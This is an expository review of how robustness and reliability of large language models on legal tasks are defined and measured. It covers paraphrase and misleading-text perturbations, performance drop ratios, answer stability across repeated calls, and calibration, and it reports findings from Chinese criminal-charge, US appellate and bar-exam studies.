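# Robustness and reliability in large language models used for legal tasks: whether they conflict, and how both are measured

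## Legal language models and the two properties in question

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and writes text in reply to requests. A legal language model is one that people use for legal tasks, whether it is a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude or one trained further on statutes and judgments. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the users into judges, who use models to triage incoming cases and draft documents, lawyers, who use them for research and contract review, and members of the public, who use them to understand a statute or procedure. All of these users need the model to give the same answer when someone only rewords a question or adds misleading material to it, which is roughly what researchers mean by robustness. They also need the answer to be legally correct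 each time they ask, which is roughly reliability. Whether making a model more robust makes it less reliable is an open question, partly because few studies measure both properties before and after a change meant to improve robustness.

A man charged with theft took a bicycle from the rack outside a library, rode it home and painted it another colour, knowing that it belonged to someone else and meaning to keep it. A police report might say that the accused removed a pedal cycle from a public stand, conveyed it to his residence and altered its appearance, aware that it was the property of another and intending to retain it. The two accounts don't differ in any legally important way, so both should get the same answer. A third account changes one fact in the first. The man owned a bicycle of the same make, had left it in the same rack, and honestly mistook this one for his own. Theft in most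 legal systems requires an intention to take what belongs to somebody else, so the third account may well need a different answer, even though it shares far more words with the first than the police report does.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, build a test around this distinction. They use perturbations, which are deliberate changes to the input, made to see whether the output changes. In machine learning, the correct answer attached to a test case is called its label. A perturbation is label-preserving if the legally correct answer stays the same, and label-changing if it alters a legally material fact or rule. They class paraphrasing, changing the defendant's gender, citing an inapplicable statute and adding irrelevant background as label-preserving. They class changes to the amount stolen, the harm done, whether the defendant acted in self-defence, and whether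 the act was intentional or negligent as label-changing. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper on people who litigate without a lawyer, takes irrelevant background to an extreme by scattering sentences about beautiful scenery through the prompt.

Deciding which facts are relevant takes legal judgment, and the answer depends on the legal question. *J&H* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats an earlier crime by the same person as irrelevant because, under Chinese criminal law, it has no bearing on what the person is guilty of now. Chen and colleagues list recidivism among the conditions that should alter an outcome. Both can be right, because a previous conviction does not affect whether a new offence is fraud or theft, but it can lengthen the sentence.

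### Legal tasks and the legal syllogism

In statute selection, a model identifies which articles of law apply to a set of facts, usually more than one. In LeCaRDv2, a collection of 55,192 Chinese criminal cases that Chen and colleagues use, the average case falls under 4.53 articles, so a model can miss an article that applies, add one that does not, or do both. Charge prediction is narrower. In *J&H*, Hu and colleagues give a model the facts and four charges, one correct and three that legal professionals easily confuse with it. Ten law graduate students annotated which crimes are confusable. Judgment prediction extends to the outcome, such as the length of a prison term, where error is measured in months.

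In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) ask a model to decide which of two parties should prevail. They distilled 500 questions from US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge dissented, and each question gives the facts and the best argument for each side. LegalBench, a well-known collection of 162 tasks, covers six kinds of legal reasoning: spotting issues, recalling rules, applying them, drawing conclusions from them, interpretation (working out what the words of a legal text mean), and understanding legal rhetoric. Research questions are the longest task. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) give models that can search the web and case law 413 research questions written by practising US attorneys. The attorneys' reference answers average 536 words.

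The meaning of "correct" varies somewhat from task to task. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme treat the party that won in court as correct, although one of the judges thought it should have lost. Drozdov and colleagues include only questions whose answers are objective enough for attorneys to agree on, and they count a response as correct only if it satisfies every item on a checklist. A low score on the appeal cases is therefore much weaker evidence of legal error than a low score on the research questions.

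Most of these tasks are based on the legal syllogism, a form of deduction with a rule (the major premise), facts (the minor premise) and a conclusion. For example, if the rule is that anyone who takes another person's property, knowing it is theirs and intending to keep it, commits theft, and a man did this, then he committed theft. *J&H* gives the example of a factory worker whose breach of safety procedures set a conveyor belt on fire. The candidate rules include arson and "negligently causing a serious accident". Hu and colleagues choose the accident charge because the facts include a factory worker and a breach of safety procedures, neither of which arson requires.

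*J&H* follows Chinese doctrine, which divides the facts of every crime into four elements: the person who acts, that person's state of mind, the conduct, and the social relationship that the law protects. The mistaken-owner account changes only the state of mind, but that is enough to stop the rule from applying to the facts. Misleading material can affect any part of the syllogism. A wrong statute affects the rule, a swapped synonym affects the facts, and a bystander's opinion about guilt directly affects the conclusion.

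### Defining the properties separately

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unperturbed inputs. Robustness means that correct answers stay correct under label-preserving changes, including adversarial ones designed to cause errors. A common measure of how far a model falls short of this is the performance drop ratio, the fraction of clean accuracy lost under a perturbation. Invariance is a weaker property, defined as the share of label-preserving changes after which the model gives the same answer, right or wrong. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 cases right. After the cases are reworded, it keeps 54 of those right answers and repeats 36 of its 40 wrong ones. Its invariance is 90 percent, but it gets only 54 cases right both times.

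Material sensitivity means that when an edit changes the correct label, the model's answer also changes, and in the right direction. The basic formula for "change alignment" in *Which Changes Matter?* counts any change of answer, so a model could earn credit for moving from one wrong statute to another. The detailed definitions in the appendix provide a better test because they score the new answer against the new correct one. The bicycle case shows how easily a model can have one of these properties without the other.

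| Plain account | Formal account | Mistaken-owner account | Invariance | Robustness | Material sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| theft | theft | not theft | yes | yes | yes |
| theft | theft | theft | yes | yes | no |
| theft | not theft | not theft | no | no | yes |
| not theft | not theft | not theft | yes | no correct answer to keep | no |
| not theft | not theft | theft | yes | no correct answer to keep | no, wrong direction |

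Four of these five models would get a perfect score for invariance on a test that only reworded the plain account. Of those four, two are wrong about the original case and three fail when the fact is changed.

For comparison with robustness, reliability is defined narrowly here as answering legal questions correctly and repeatably, with confidence that matches the chance of being right. Repeatability, or stability, means that the model reaches the same conclusion each time it receives the identical question. Stability differs from robustness because the wording of the input does not change. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also distinguish stability, which concerns how much a model's answers vary over many calls, from confidence, which is how sure the model is of a single answer. A model could report 90 percent confidence that the landlord should win on one call and 90 percent confidence that the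 tenant should win on the next.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so answers given with 80 percent confidence should be right 80 percent of the time (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). Calibration does not guarantee usefulness, because a model that is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in picking out the wrong answers. Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers instead of abstaining.

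Improving one of these parts of reliability can even worsen another. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models put risks into words, found that raising the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word) improved calibration slightly but reduced consistency considerably. The study was not about law, and the size of the effect may differ for legal questions, but the result is still a good reason to report stability and calibration as separate numbers.

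### What studies call reliability

Definitions of reliability vary across the literature. NIST, the US standards institute, takes its definition from an international standard, under which a product is reliable if it keeps doing what it is supposed to do, without failing, over a stated period and in stated circumstances. That definition could cover almost anything a user requires. Drozdov and colleagues use a much stricter and more concrete one, under which every required point must be present and every cited authority must pass verification. They ran each model once per question and did not reword anything, so their figure does not measure stability or robustness.

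Other papers treat robustness as part of reliability. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025) counts both reworded questions and repeated identical prompts as checks of reliability. *Beyond Hallucinations* (2025), which computes a composite reliability score for open-source models, calls robustness an essential component of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues, writing about agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and deliberately keep all four separate from raw capability. As a result, their measure of outcome consistency gives a perfect score to an agent that fails every task on every run, which is odd from a lawyer's point of view.

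General surveys of robustness often treat reliability as part of robustness, rather than the reverse. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, note that the field has no standard definitions and define robustness as maintaining "consistent performance, reliability, and adherence to intended behaviour". Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, also include reliability in robustness, but the reliability term in their formula covers inputs for which the correct answer has changed, which is much closer to material sensitivity. The legal survey by Hu and colleagues places robustness under trustworthiness, next to fairness, and uses "reasoning reliability" to mean whether the steps of an argument hold.

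The definitions of reliability and robustness can determine in advance whether a study finds a conflict between them. Rabanser and colleagues' overall score is the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness, with safety reported separately. Suppose a new training method raises robustness by 0.30 and lowers predictability by 0.20. The overall score rises by about 0.03, so a reader who saw only that score would conclude that the system had become more reliable, even though its users are now less able to tell which answers to check. Kumar and Mishra's definition also hides a conflict, because it includes accuracy in robustness. A method that made answers more consistent but less accurate would not count as improving robustness. Detecting a trade-off therefore requires defining and measuring the two properties separately. NIST states that accuracy and robustness "can be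 in tension", but that statement does not establish how often the tension arises in legal work or how large it is.

### Three possible conflicts

Common ways to improve a legal language model include prompting, fine-tuning and retrieval. Prompting changes the instructions or examples in the input without changing the model. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples, which alters its internal parameters. Retrieval fetches statutes, cases or other documents and adds them to the input. Retrieval can make a large difference. In Drozdov and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 42.9 percent of the research questions fully correctly with search tools and 8.7 percent without them, though the version without tools also had to answer in a single step.

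Each of these tools might improve robustness but weaken something else, most obviously the model's attention to facts. Fine-tuning that rewards a model for giving the same answer to similar texts could lead it to treat the plain and mistaken-owner accounts of the bicycle alike, because their wording is so close. Kumar and Mishra warn that rigidly enforced consistency could limit how well a model adapts to new inputs, although they offer this as a conceptual point and not as an experimental finding. Robustness and material sensitivity could also improve together. A model that worked from the elements of the offence would ignore "pedal cycle" and notice the honest mistake, because only the mistake bears on those elements. Which of the two happens presumably depends on the method, so tests need to include both kinds of change.

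*J&H* includes the statute for the correct charge in some test prompts and the statute for a wrong charge in others, with a note that the model may refer to it. A model that ignored all supplied authority would not be misled by the wrong statute, but it would also gain nothing from the right one. That would be a serious limitation, given what retrieval adds to legal research. A model should instead check whether the supplied rule fits the facts. Testing with only false authority cannot distinguish a model that does this from one that ignores all supplied authority.

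The remaining conflict is between answering every question and answering only when sure. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) reported that the models of that time frequently gave plausible answers to legal questions written with false premises, and that they predicted their own errors imperfectly. Declining to answer would have been better, and Zhang and colleagues' survey accepts "NotKnown" as a valid output when an input lies far from a model's training data. But declining lowers coverage, the share of questions answered. Suppose a model answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 54 right. If it is made to answer the other 40 and gets 16 of them right, its score over all the questions rises from 54 to 70 percent, but its wrong answers increase from 6 to 30. Robustness scores have the same ambiguity. A model that gives the correct charge, then withdraws it after reading a misleading opinion, has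 failed to keep its correct answer, but many lawyers would still prefer that to a confident switch to the wrong charge.

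## Robustness to rephrased and misleading case descriptions

A robustness test starts with cases whose correct answers are known. Researchers alter each case, lawyers confirm that the correct answer hasn't changed, and the model answers both versions. For the bicycle theft, the altered version might be the police report, or the plain account with a remark about the weather added at the end. The lawyers' check is slow and expensive, and several of the studies below replace it with a program or omit it.

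Clean accuracy is the baseline, and three further numbers summarise the comparison:

- accuracy under perturbation = cases right after the change ÷ all cases
- performance drop ratio = 1 − (accuracy under perturbation ÷ clean accuracy)
- attack success rate = cases right before and wrong after ÷ cases right before

The performance drop ratio and the attack success rate are similar measures but can differ a lot. The model in the earlier example got 60 of 100 cases right and kept 54 of those answers after rewording. If three of its wrong answers became right, its accuracy would fall only from 60 to 57 percent, a performance drop ratio of 5 percent. Its attack success rate would be 10 percent, because it lost six of its 60 right answers. The performance drop ratio can never exceed the attack success rate, because newly correct answers offset the lost ones. The attack success rate is closer to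 what robustness means, since it counts only correct answers that became wrong.

### Synonyms, inserted elements and leading questions

Hu and colleagues report the performance drop ratio in *J&H*. They took the facts of 3,323 Chinese criminal cases from LEVEN (a collection built for detecting events in legal documents) and 15,806 from CAIL2018 (built for judgment prediction), and updated the charges to current law. They shuffled the four charges for each case. Besides the list of confusable crimes, legal experts annotated the four elements of each offence, synonyms for the words expressing them, and scene-setting sentences with no legal effect.

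The five models were GPT-3.5-turbo, Baichuan2-7B-chat, ChatGLM3-6B, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned in Chinese, and Farui, Alibaba Cloud's legal model. All date from 2023 or 2024, so the scores don't describe current models, but the contrast between kinds of change is more likely to still hold. The table gives performance drop ratios on LEVEN, where a minus sign means accuracy rose. Hu and colleagues describe the CAIL2018 results as quite similar.

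| Model | Clean accuracy | Random word to ordinary synonym | Legal element to ordinary synonym | Legal element to legal synonym | Elements from a similar crime's cases | Elements from a similar crime's statute | Question names a similar crime | Previous similar crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | 0.777 | −0.64% | 0.51% | 7.08% | 12.36% | 31.27% | 15.96% | 7.59% |
| ChatGLM3 | 0.734 | −0.54% | 1.77% | 7.22% | 5.18% | 12.26% | 26.98% | 7.08% |
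| GPT-3.5 | 0.671 | 0.00% | 0.75% | 7.15% | 2.98% | 11.18% | 22.65% | 1.64% |
| Llama 3 | 0.679 | −1.33% | 1.33% | 9.72% | 17.53% | 36.67% | 25.77% | 36.38% |
| Farui | 0.849 | 0.24% | 0.47% | 5.42% | 4.95% | 12.13% | 10.72% | 5.06% |

Hu and colleagues found that replacing a random word with an ordinary synonym barely changed accuracy. Replacing words that express the elements with legal synonyms lowered every model's accuracy by about 5 to 10 percent, but replacing the same kinds of words with ordinary synonyms lowered it by less than 2 percent. The larger drop therefore came from the added legal vocabulary, rather than from the importance of the words replaced. Wording also mattered in the scene-setting sentences. Adding "It was a fine day" left four models within about half a percent of their clean accuracy and slightly improved Llama 3. An equally irrelevant sentence about a dark night,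 perfect for murder, hurt all five models more, lowering their accuracy by 0.45 to 5.30 percent.

Accuracy fell far more when Hu and colleagues summarised the four elements of a similar crime and appended the summary to the case facts. Summaries drawn from the similar crime's cases lowered accuracy by 2.98 to 17.53 percent, and those drawn from its statute lowered it by 11.18 to 36.67 percent. The models were not necessarily wrong to react. Because the summary comes at the end of the case facts, a careful reader could take it for further conduct by the same defendant, and then two of the four charges might fit.

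Naming the wrong crime in the question avoids that doubt, because the facts stay the same and the prompt only asks whether the defendant committed the similar crime or some other one. Accuracy still fell by 10.72 to 26.98 percent. A leading question shouldn't sway a lawyer, so this is probably the clearest evidence of fragility among these tests. Adding a sentence that said the perpetrator had previously committed the similar crime lowered accuracy by less than 8 percent for four of the models but by more than a third for Llama 3. *J&H* also supplies statutes and other people's opinions, which raise the separate question of when a model should rely on the material it is given.

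Chen and colleagues come closest to a newer replication, building on *J&H* and using GPT-5.2. They constructed 8,000 short criminal cases for controlled perturbations and asked for the applicable statutes instead of one charge out of four. When they inserted misleading text that should not have changed the answer, they report an attack success rate of 56.25 percent for the plain model, which gave an identical answer in only 5.73 percent of comparisons.

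Misleading material evidently still worked on GPT-5.2, a much newer model than GPT-3.5, but these numbers don't show whether it worked better or worse than before. An answer that lists several statutes counts as different if a single statute is added or dropped, and the insertions include instructions that try to force a verdict. The attack success rate also seems to follow a different formula from the one above. Chen and colleagues report that under 1 percent of originally correct answers stayed correct, whereas under the usual formula an attack success rate of 56 percent would leave 44 percent correct.

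### Reading the performance drop ratio

Inserting elements from the similar crime's statute reduced Farui's accuracy from 0.849 to 0.746 and GPT-3.5's from 0.671 to 0.596. Farui still answered 15 more questions in every hundred correctly, although GPT-3.5 looks slightly more robust because its accuracy fell by 11.18 percent, compared with 12.13 percent for Farui. Farui is therefore the better choice of the two for cases with this sort of misleading material.

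Guessing also complicates the comparison, because a model that picks at random among four options scores about 0.25 before and after any perturbation, and so gets a perfect ratio of zero. Subtracting 0.25 from each score gives a rough measure of accuracy above chance. On that measure, Farui lost 17.2 percent and GPT-3.5 lost 17.8 percent, which reverses their order. The two ratios are therefore too close to rank the models, and a ratio should be reported with the accuracies before and after perturbation.

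Hu and colleagues conclude that legal models are more robust than general ones, but Farui was the only legal model they tested. Its ratios were smaller than GPT-3.5's for legal synonyms and the leading question, but larger for both kinds of inserted elements and the previous crime. Farui was the most accurate model in all of these tests, before and after the change, which is a good reason to prefer it but mostly shows accuracy rather than robustness.

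### Stable scores with changing answers

Let *a* be the share of cases where a right answer becomes wrong, *b* the share where a wrong answer becomes right, and *c* the share where one wrong answer replaces another. Accuracy changes by *b* − *a*, while the share of changed answers is *a* + *b* + *c*, so accuracy cannot rise or fall by more than the share of changed answers. Llama 3's accuracy fell from 0.679 to 0.430 when statutory elements were inserted, so at least 24.9 percent of its answers changed.

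A model can keep the same score even if some of its answers change. GPT-3.5 scored 0.671 both before and after the ordinary synonyms were substituted. Its answers may all have stayed the same, but the score would also be unchanged if a tenth of all its answers went from right to wrong and another tenth went from wrong to right.

For *JUDICIOUS* (2025), Dai and Lin chose 11 Chinese criminal charges and assembled 50 cases for each, five real and 45 written by language models. They then made 13 versions of every case by adding a detail about the defendant's age, wealth, gender, sexual orientation or appearance, which produced 7,150 altered cases alongside the 550 originals. None of these details should affect the charge. They kept ages between 18 and 75, because criminal law tends to be more lenient outside that range. Gender could still matter, however, because rape is one of the 11 charges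 and some legal systems define it as an act by a man.

Three general models and three legal ones, all fairly small, had to name the charge. Dai and Lin left out statutes and prison terms because most of the models did badly on them. They sorted each answer as the same as the true charge, more serious, lighter, or "other", and measured agreement between the ordinary and altered cases with Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

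kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For one of the general models, Llama2-Chinese-Chat, the added details raised the share of correct charges by only 0.4 to 4 percentage points, but its kappa was between 0.159 and 0.270. If a model's answers split 60 to 40 between two categories both times, chance agreement would be 52 percent, and a kappa of 0.2 would mean that about 38 percent of the answers had switched category. Llama2-Chinese-Chat would have seemed robust if only accuracy had been reported. Some of the switching may be random, though, and asking the ordinary cases twice would have shown how much.

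Four of the other models had kappas above 0.7 in nearly every comparison, and the fifth, DISC-LawLLM, ranged from 0.534 to 0.693. Lawyer-LLaMA, one of the legal models, did much worse when the defendant was good-looking. Its share of correct charges dropped by 56.9 points and its kappa fell to 0.038. It also scored 0.960 out of 1 on a third measure, meant to detect lenient or harsh judgments. That score could reflect extreme leniency towards attractive people, or the model may have stopped answering the question. The formula counts "other" answers together with lighter charges, and "other" includes replies that name no charge.

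More recently, *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) reported a small test on European human rights cases. Rewording the question, with the facts and the legal authority unchanged, altered the verdict in 13.8 to 23.3 percent of cases, depending on the model. Each model was tested on at most 30 cases, so only four to seven verdicts changed per model, and the differences between models mean little. These results don't conflict with the much smaller apparent effect in the ordinary-synonym column of *J&H*, which reports net accuracy instead of counting changed verdicts. Swapping one word, as *J&H* does, is also a smaller change than rewording a whole question.

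Rephrasing also changes models' answers outside law. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had a model write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 general multiple-choice questions, then tested 34 models on them. On average, models gave different answers to different wordings of 15 to 30 percent of the questions. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51). Among larger models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate (0.79). Consistency may therefore be a fair sign of quality in a strong model, but a weak model can be consistent by repeating the same wrong answer.

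Accuracy also fell for most of those models when the wording changed. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that some models had been trained on the older questions and had partly memorized them. If so, part of the drop under paraphrase comes from the loss of familiar wording. Legal tests built from published judgments have the same problem, because the original text is the version most likely to be in a model's training data.

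### Typing errors, replaced words and padding

Many people make typing errors when they ask a model legal questions, and scanned documents often contain misread characters. Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, tested the effect of such errors using LEXam, a collection of law exam questions in English and German. They used 500 multiple-choice questions and 400 open questions in each language. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the open answers from 1 to 5 against expert-written reference answers.

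In one test they inserted random characters into the questions, at a reported rate of 30 percent per character, and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions stayed at 0.74 in English but fell from 0.51 to 0.47 in German, a performance drop ratio of about 8 percent. The open-answer score fell from 4.14 to 4.02 in English and from 3.62 to 3.19 in German, so an English-only test would have missed most of the effect.

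In the other test, a program replaced about 15 percent of the words. Scores fell for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and the older Gemini 1.5 Flash, especially on the open questions. Ioannou and colleagues conclude that changes of meaning hurt models more than changes of spelling, often dramatically. But their program chooses words that fit the surrounding sentence, and such words can still change its meaning, for example if "buyer" replaces "seller". With that many words replaced, some of the exam questions had probably become different questions, yet the scoring model still compared the answers with the original reference answers. It would then have counted a correct answer to the new question as an error.

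Their results on a general language test support the same conclusion. The test asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). After the word replacements, Gemini 1.5 Flash overwhelmingly answered "neutral" in most languages. Ioannou and colleagues interpret this as choosing a safe answer under uncertainty. But replacing words at random often breaks the link between two sentences, so "neutral" may be correct.

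*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* reports a smaller experiment that tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini on 100 English questions from LEXam. One set of tests put a typing error in every second, third or fourth word. Another added sentences about scenery, either 10 or 30 on each side of the question, or two between every sentence of the question and every answer option. Accuracy generally fell, though more typing errors didn't always mean a lower score, and the ranking of the three models changed.

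With 100 questions, the sampling error on each score is around five percentage points, so the shifts in ranking could well be chance, and the authors call the experiment a primer. Their use of scenery as filler is still worth copying, because it contains nothing that anyone could mistake for a legal fact, so a lawyer hardly needs to check that the correct answer is unchanged. They expect padding closer to the subject to do more harm, and the sentence in *J&H* about a night fit for murder seems to support this.

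### When a paraphrase changes the law

All of these tests assume that the altered case has the same correct answer as the original. A sensible paraphrase of an ordinary question usually keeps the same answer, but paraphrasing a legal case is more likely to change it, because the law attaches different consequences to words that people use almost interchangeably.

Suppose a statute says that the court *shall* order the return of stolen property, and a paraphrase says that the court *may* order it. "Shall" normally imposes a duty, and "may" normally gives a choice. The paraphrase changes the answer from yes to no if the question is whether the judge must order the property's return, but the answer stays yes if the question is whether the judge has the power to order it. Because the effect of an edit on the label depends on the question, a list of approved synonyms can't determine in advance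 which edits preserve the label.

Replacing "knowingly" with "recklessly" can also change the outcome of a case. A dealer who knowingly sells stolen bicycles is aware that they are stolen. One who sells them recklessly sees a serious risk that they are stolen and sells them anyway. Under a law that requires knowledge, only the first dealer is guilty, but if recklessness is enough, both are. Chen and colleagues therefore count a change between knowing and unknowing participation as a label-changing edit. A program that picks words by how well they fit the sentence may swap the two adverbs, since both fit before "sold".

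Changing a number can do the same damage while leaving nearly all the words in place. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), which uses deliberately misleading edits, alters, for example, a European rule that requires the Commission to inform the Council when an amount reaches 2,800 million ECU (the unit that preceded the euro). The edit raises the threshold to 2,900 million and adds some invented official wording. The result still reads like a legal text, but it no longer requires the Commission to inform the Council at 2,850 million.

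Researchers often use a language model to check paraphrases. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which isn't about law, prompts a model to check whether two questions have the same intent and meaning, with no constraint added or removed. This instruction is reasonable but somewhat circular in law. A checking model that misses the difference between "shall" and "may" will approve a paraphrase that swaps them. A tested model that also misses the difference will then give the same answer to both versions and pass, while a model that noticed it will change its answer and fail.

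Lunardi and colleagues instead checked their paraphrases indirectly. Average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the last of their five paraphrases, which they take as evidence that the versions are equivalent. The equal averages show that neither set was harder overall, but both could contain the same share of faulty paraphrases. They acknowledge that manual checks are still to come.

Hu and colleagues were more careful, because legal experts annotated their synonyms. But an expert who approves a synonym for a dictionary hasn't necessarily read it in every case where a program will use it. Three different models lost almost the same share of their accuracy to legal synonyms (7.08, 7.15 and 7.22 percent), which is roughly what we would expect if a fixed share of the substitutions had made the official answer wrong. A weakness common to all three models would look the same, so we can't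 tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

A second group of lawyers can check whether an edit changes the correct answer by answering the altered cases without seeing the originals. If they reach a different answer, the case should be moved to the label-changing edits or removed from the test. If 7 percent of supposedly harmless paraphrases change the correct answer, a model with perfect legal judgment will show a 7 percent drop, and a model that ignores the altered words will look more robust. Training on such pairs would be worse, because it would reward the model for overlooking legally important differences.

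## Correctness, repeatability and confidence in legal answers

Lawyers can check that an edit to a question preserves the correct answer only if they agree on what that answer is. They usually agree about exam questions but often disagree about disputes that reach an appeal court. This disagreement makes correctness the hardest part of reliability to measure, even though measuring it only involves comparing answers with an answer key. Researchers can measure stability without a key by running the identical question repeatedly. To measure calibration, they need a key and a confidence figure for every answer.

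### Whose answer counts as right

*The Lawyer That Never Thinks* (Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) quotes a practice question for the US bar exam. Police investigating a murder ask the suspect's aunt whether she knows where they could find firearms, and she fetches a pistol from a bedroom. It turns out to be the murder weapon, and the suspect asks the court to quash his indictment. The official answer is that he will fail, because a private citizen obtained the pistol. GPT-4 chose that answer on its first attempt but the opposite one on its second, reasoning that the aunt had acted as an agent of the police. A defence lawyer might well argue the same, but the exam allows only one right answer, so the second attempt counts as an error.

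Blair-Stanek and Van Durme treated the court's decision as the correct answer in each of the 500 split appeals. They expected a good model to score a little over 50 percent, because the winning side probably had slightly better arguments and because, in a common-law system, the decision itself moved the law in that side's favour, making the court's answer somewhat more correct.

The way Blair-Stanek and Van Durme prepared the questions makes the answer key even less reliable. They had OpenAI's o1 model condense each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They told it to change the names, because models had almost certainly seen the original opinions, and to make both arguments equally strong. The judges had full briefs and the whole record, so the summary may omit whatever decided the case for the majority. The three main models agreed with one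 another 70 to 79 percent of the time, but with the court only 46 to 54 percent. Perhaps the summaries favour one side, or perhaps similar training makes the models answer alike.

Judges' decisions are also a questionable answer key when something other than the law influences them. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Different versions of the case varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, whereas sympathy had swayed the judges. GPT-4o would therefore score badly when graded against the judges' decisions, but higher than the judges when graded on following precedent.

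Some questions that clients ask have no answer key. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* covers 158,388 decisions by five AI systems on whether to break a contract when a more profitable deal comes along and damages would fully compensate the other side. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breach 100 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 percent of the time. Both models answered almost uniformly but gave opposite advice, so a model's uniformity is not evidence that its advice is right.

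Uniformity still matters to a court. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that language models aren't yet fit to help judges interpret contracts and statutes. One objection is a "reliability gap", which concerns whether the method is consistent and reproducible enough to trust. Anyone can test consistency by asking a model the same question again, even when nobody knows the right answer.

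### Twenty identical calls

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme define stability for a single question:

stability = calls that return the most common answer ÷ all calls

If a model says in 14 of 20 calls that the second party should win, and in the other six that the first party should, its stability is 14/20, or 70 percent. With only two possible answers, stability can't fall below 50 percent. A question counts as unstable if its stability is below 100 percent. At 70 percent stability, two lawyers who each asked once would get opposite answers 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

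They put every question to each model 20 times, for 10,000 calls per model. They set the temperature to 0, so that the model should always pick the most likely next word, and chose the other available settings to minimise randomness. They had each model reason step by step, then asked it in a follow-up request which party should prevail.

| Model | Unstable questions | Share unstable | Agreement with the court |
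|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 of 500 | 10.6% | 52.89% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 | 43.0% | 53.88% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 of 500 | 50.4% | 46.44% |

GPT-4o was unstable on four times as many questions as Claude 3.5, but it agreed with the court slightly more often. A little algebra shows why this can happen. Let *m* be the share of questions on which a model's most common answer is right, and suppose its stability is *s* on every question. Then:

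accuracy = *m* × *s* + (1 − *m*) × (1 − *s*)

If *m* is 0.55, raising stability from 70 to 100 percent lifts accuracy from 52 to 55 percent. If *m* is 0.45, the same improvement lowers accuracy from 48 to 45 percent. Greater stability makes the model give its usual answer more often, which raises accuracy when that answer is more often right than wrong and lowers it when the answer is more often wrong.

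Blair-Stanek and Van Durme give a margin of 0.98 points for each agreement figure and conclude that Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o did slightly better than chance. That margin treats all 10,000 calls as independent, but the 20 calls on each question mostly return the same answer. With 500 questions, a margin of around four points is more realistic, and within that margin none of the three models is clearly different from chance. The results show that a very large difference in stability can come with almost no difference in accuracy. Stability and accuracy may still be related, since Gemini 1.5 was the least stable model and also agreed least often with the court.

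Nobody outside the companies knows exactly why the answers vary at temperature 0, but one likely cause is rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. If two candidate words have almost equal scores, that change can alter which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards can then differ. Calls may also go to different servers, whose hardware rounds slightly differently.

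The unstable questions differed a lot from model to model. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three, compared with the 11.5 expected by chance. The correlations between the models' stabilities were 0.12 to 0.18, so a question's instability in one model predicted little about its stability in another. The real shares of unstable questions are probably higher than those in the table, because a question with a true stability of 95 percent would get the same answer in all 20 calls 36 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 20).

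A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. On one question, the answers that upheld a restriction on commercial speech found that it went no further than necessary, while those that struck it down found that it did. A user who asks once sees only a well-argued case for one side, though some would say that this variation does no harm on a close question, and that a 14 to 6 split usefully indicates how close the question is. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall James Shull, a Virginia judge whom the state's supreme court removed from the bench after he tossed a coin to resolve a custody dispute. The parties to such a dispute are entitled to a decision based on reasons, even though a coin may well pick the better parent.

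o1, tested on 50 of the questions, was unstable on 14 of them (28 percent, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points). OpenAI fixes o1's temperature at 1, which should have made its answers more random than GPT-4o's, but o1 was probably still more stable, perhaps because it reasons at greater length before answering.

### Repeats with other tasks and newer models

Alsagheer and colleagues tested how much answers vary in ordinary use by giving six models bar exam questions and reasoning puzzles at default settings. Each model answered every question twice in each of six sessions over 30 days, giving 12 responses per question. Their test-retest score is the proportion of identical responses. Because they didn't set the temperature to 0, and companies may have updated the models during the month, a changed answer could have several causes. The test is therefore less useful for explaining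 instability, but closer to what a law firm would experience.

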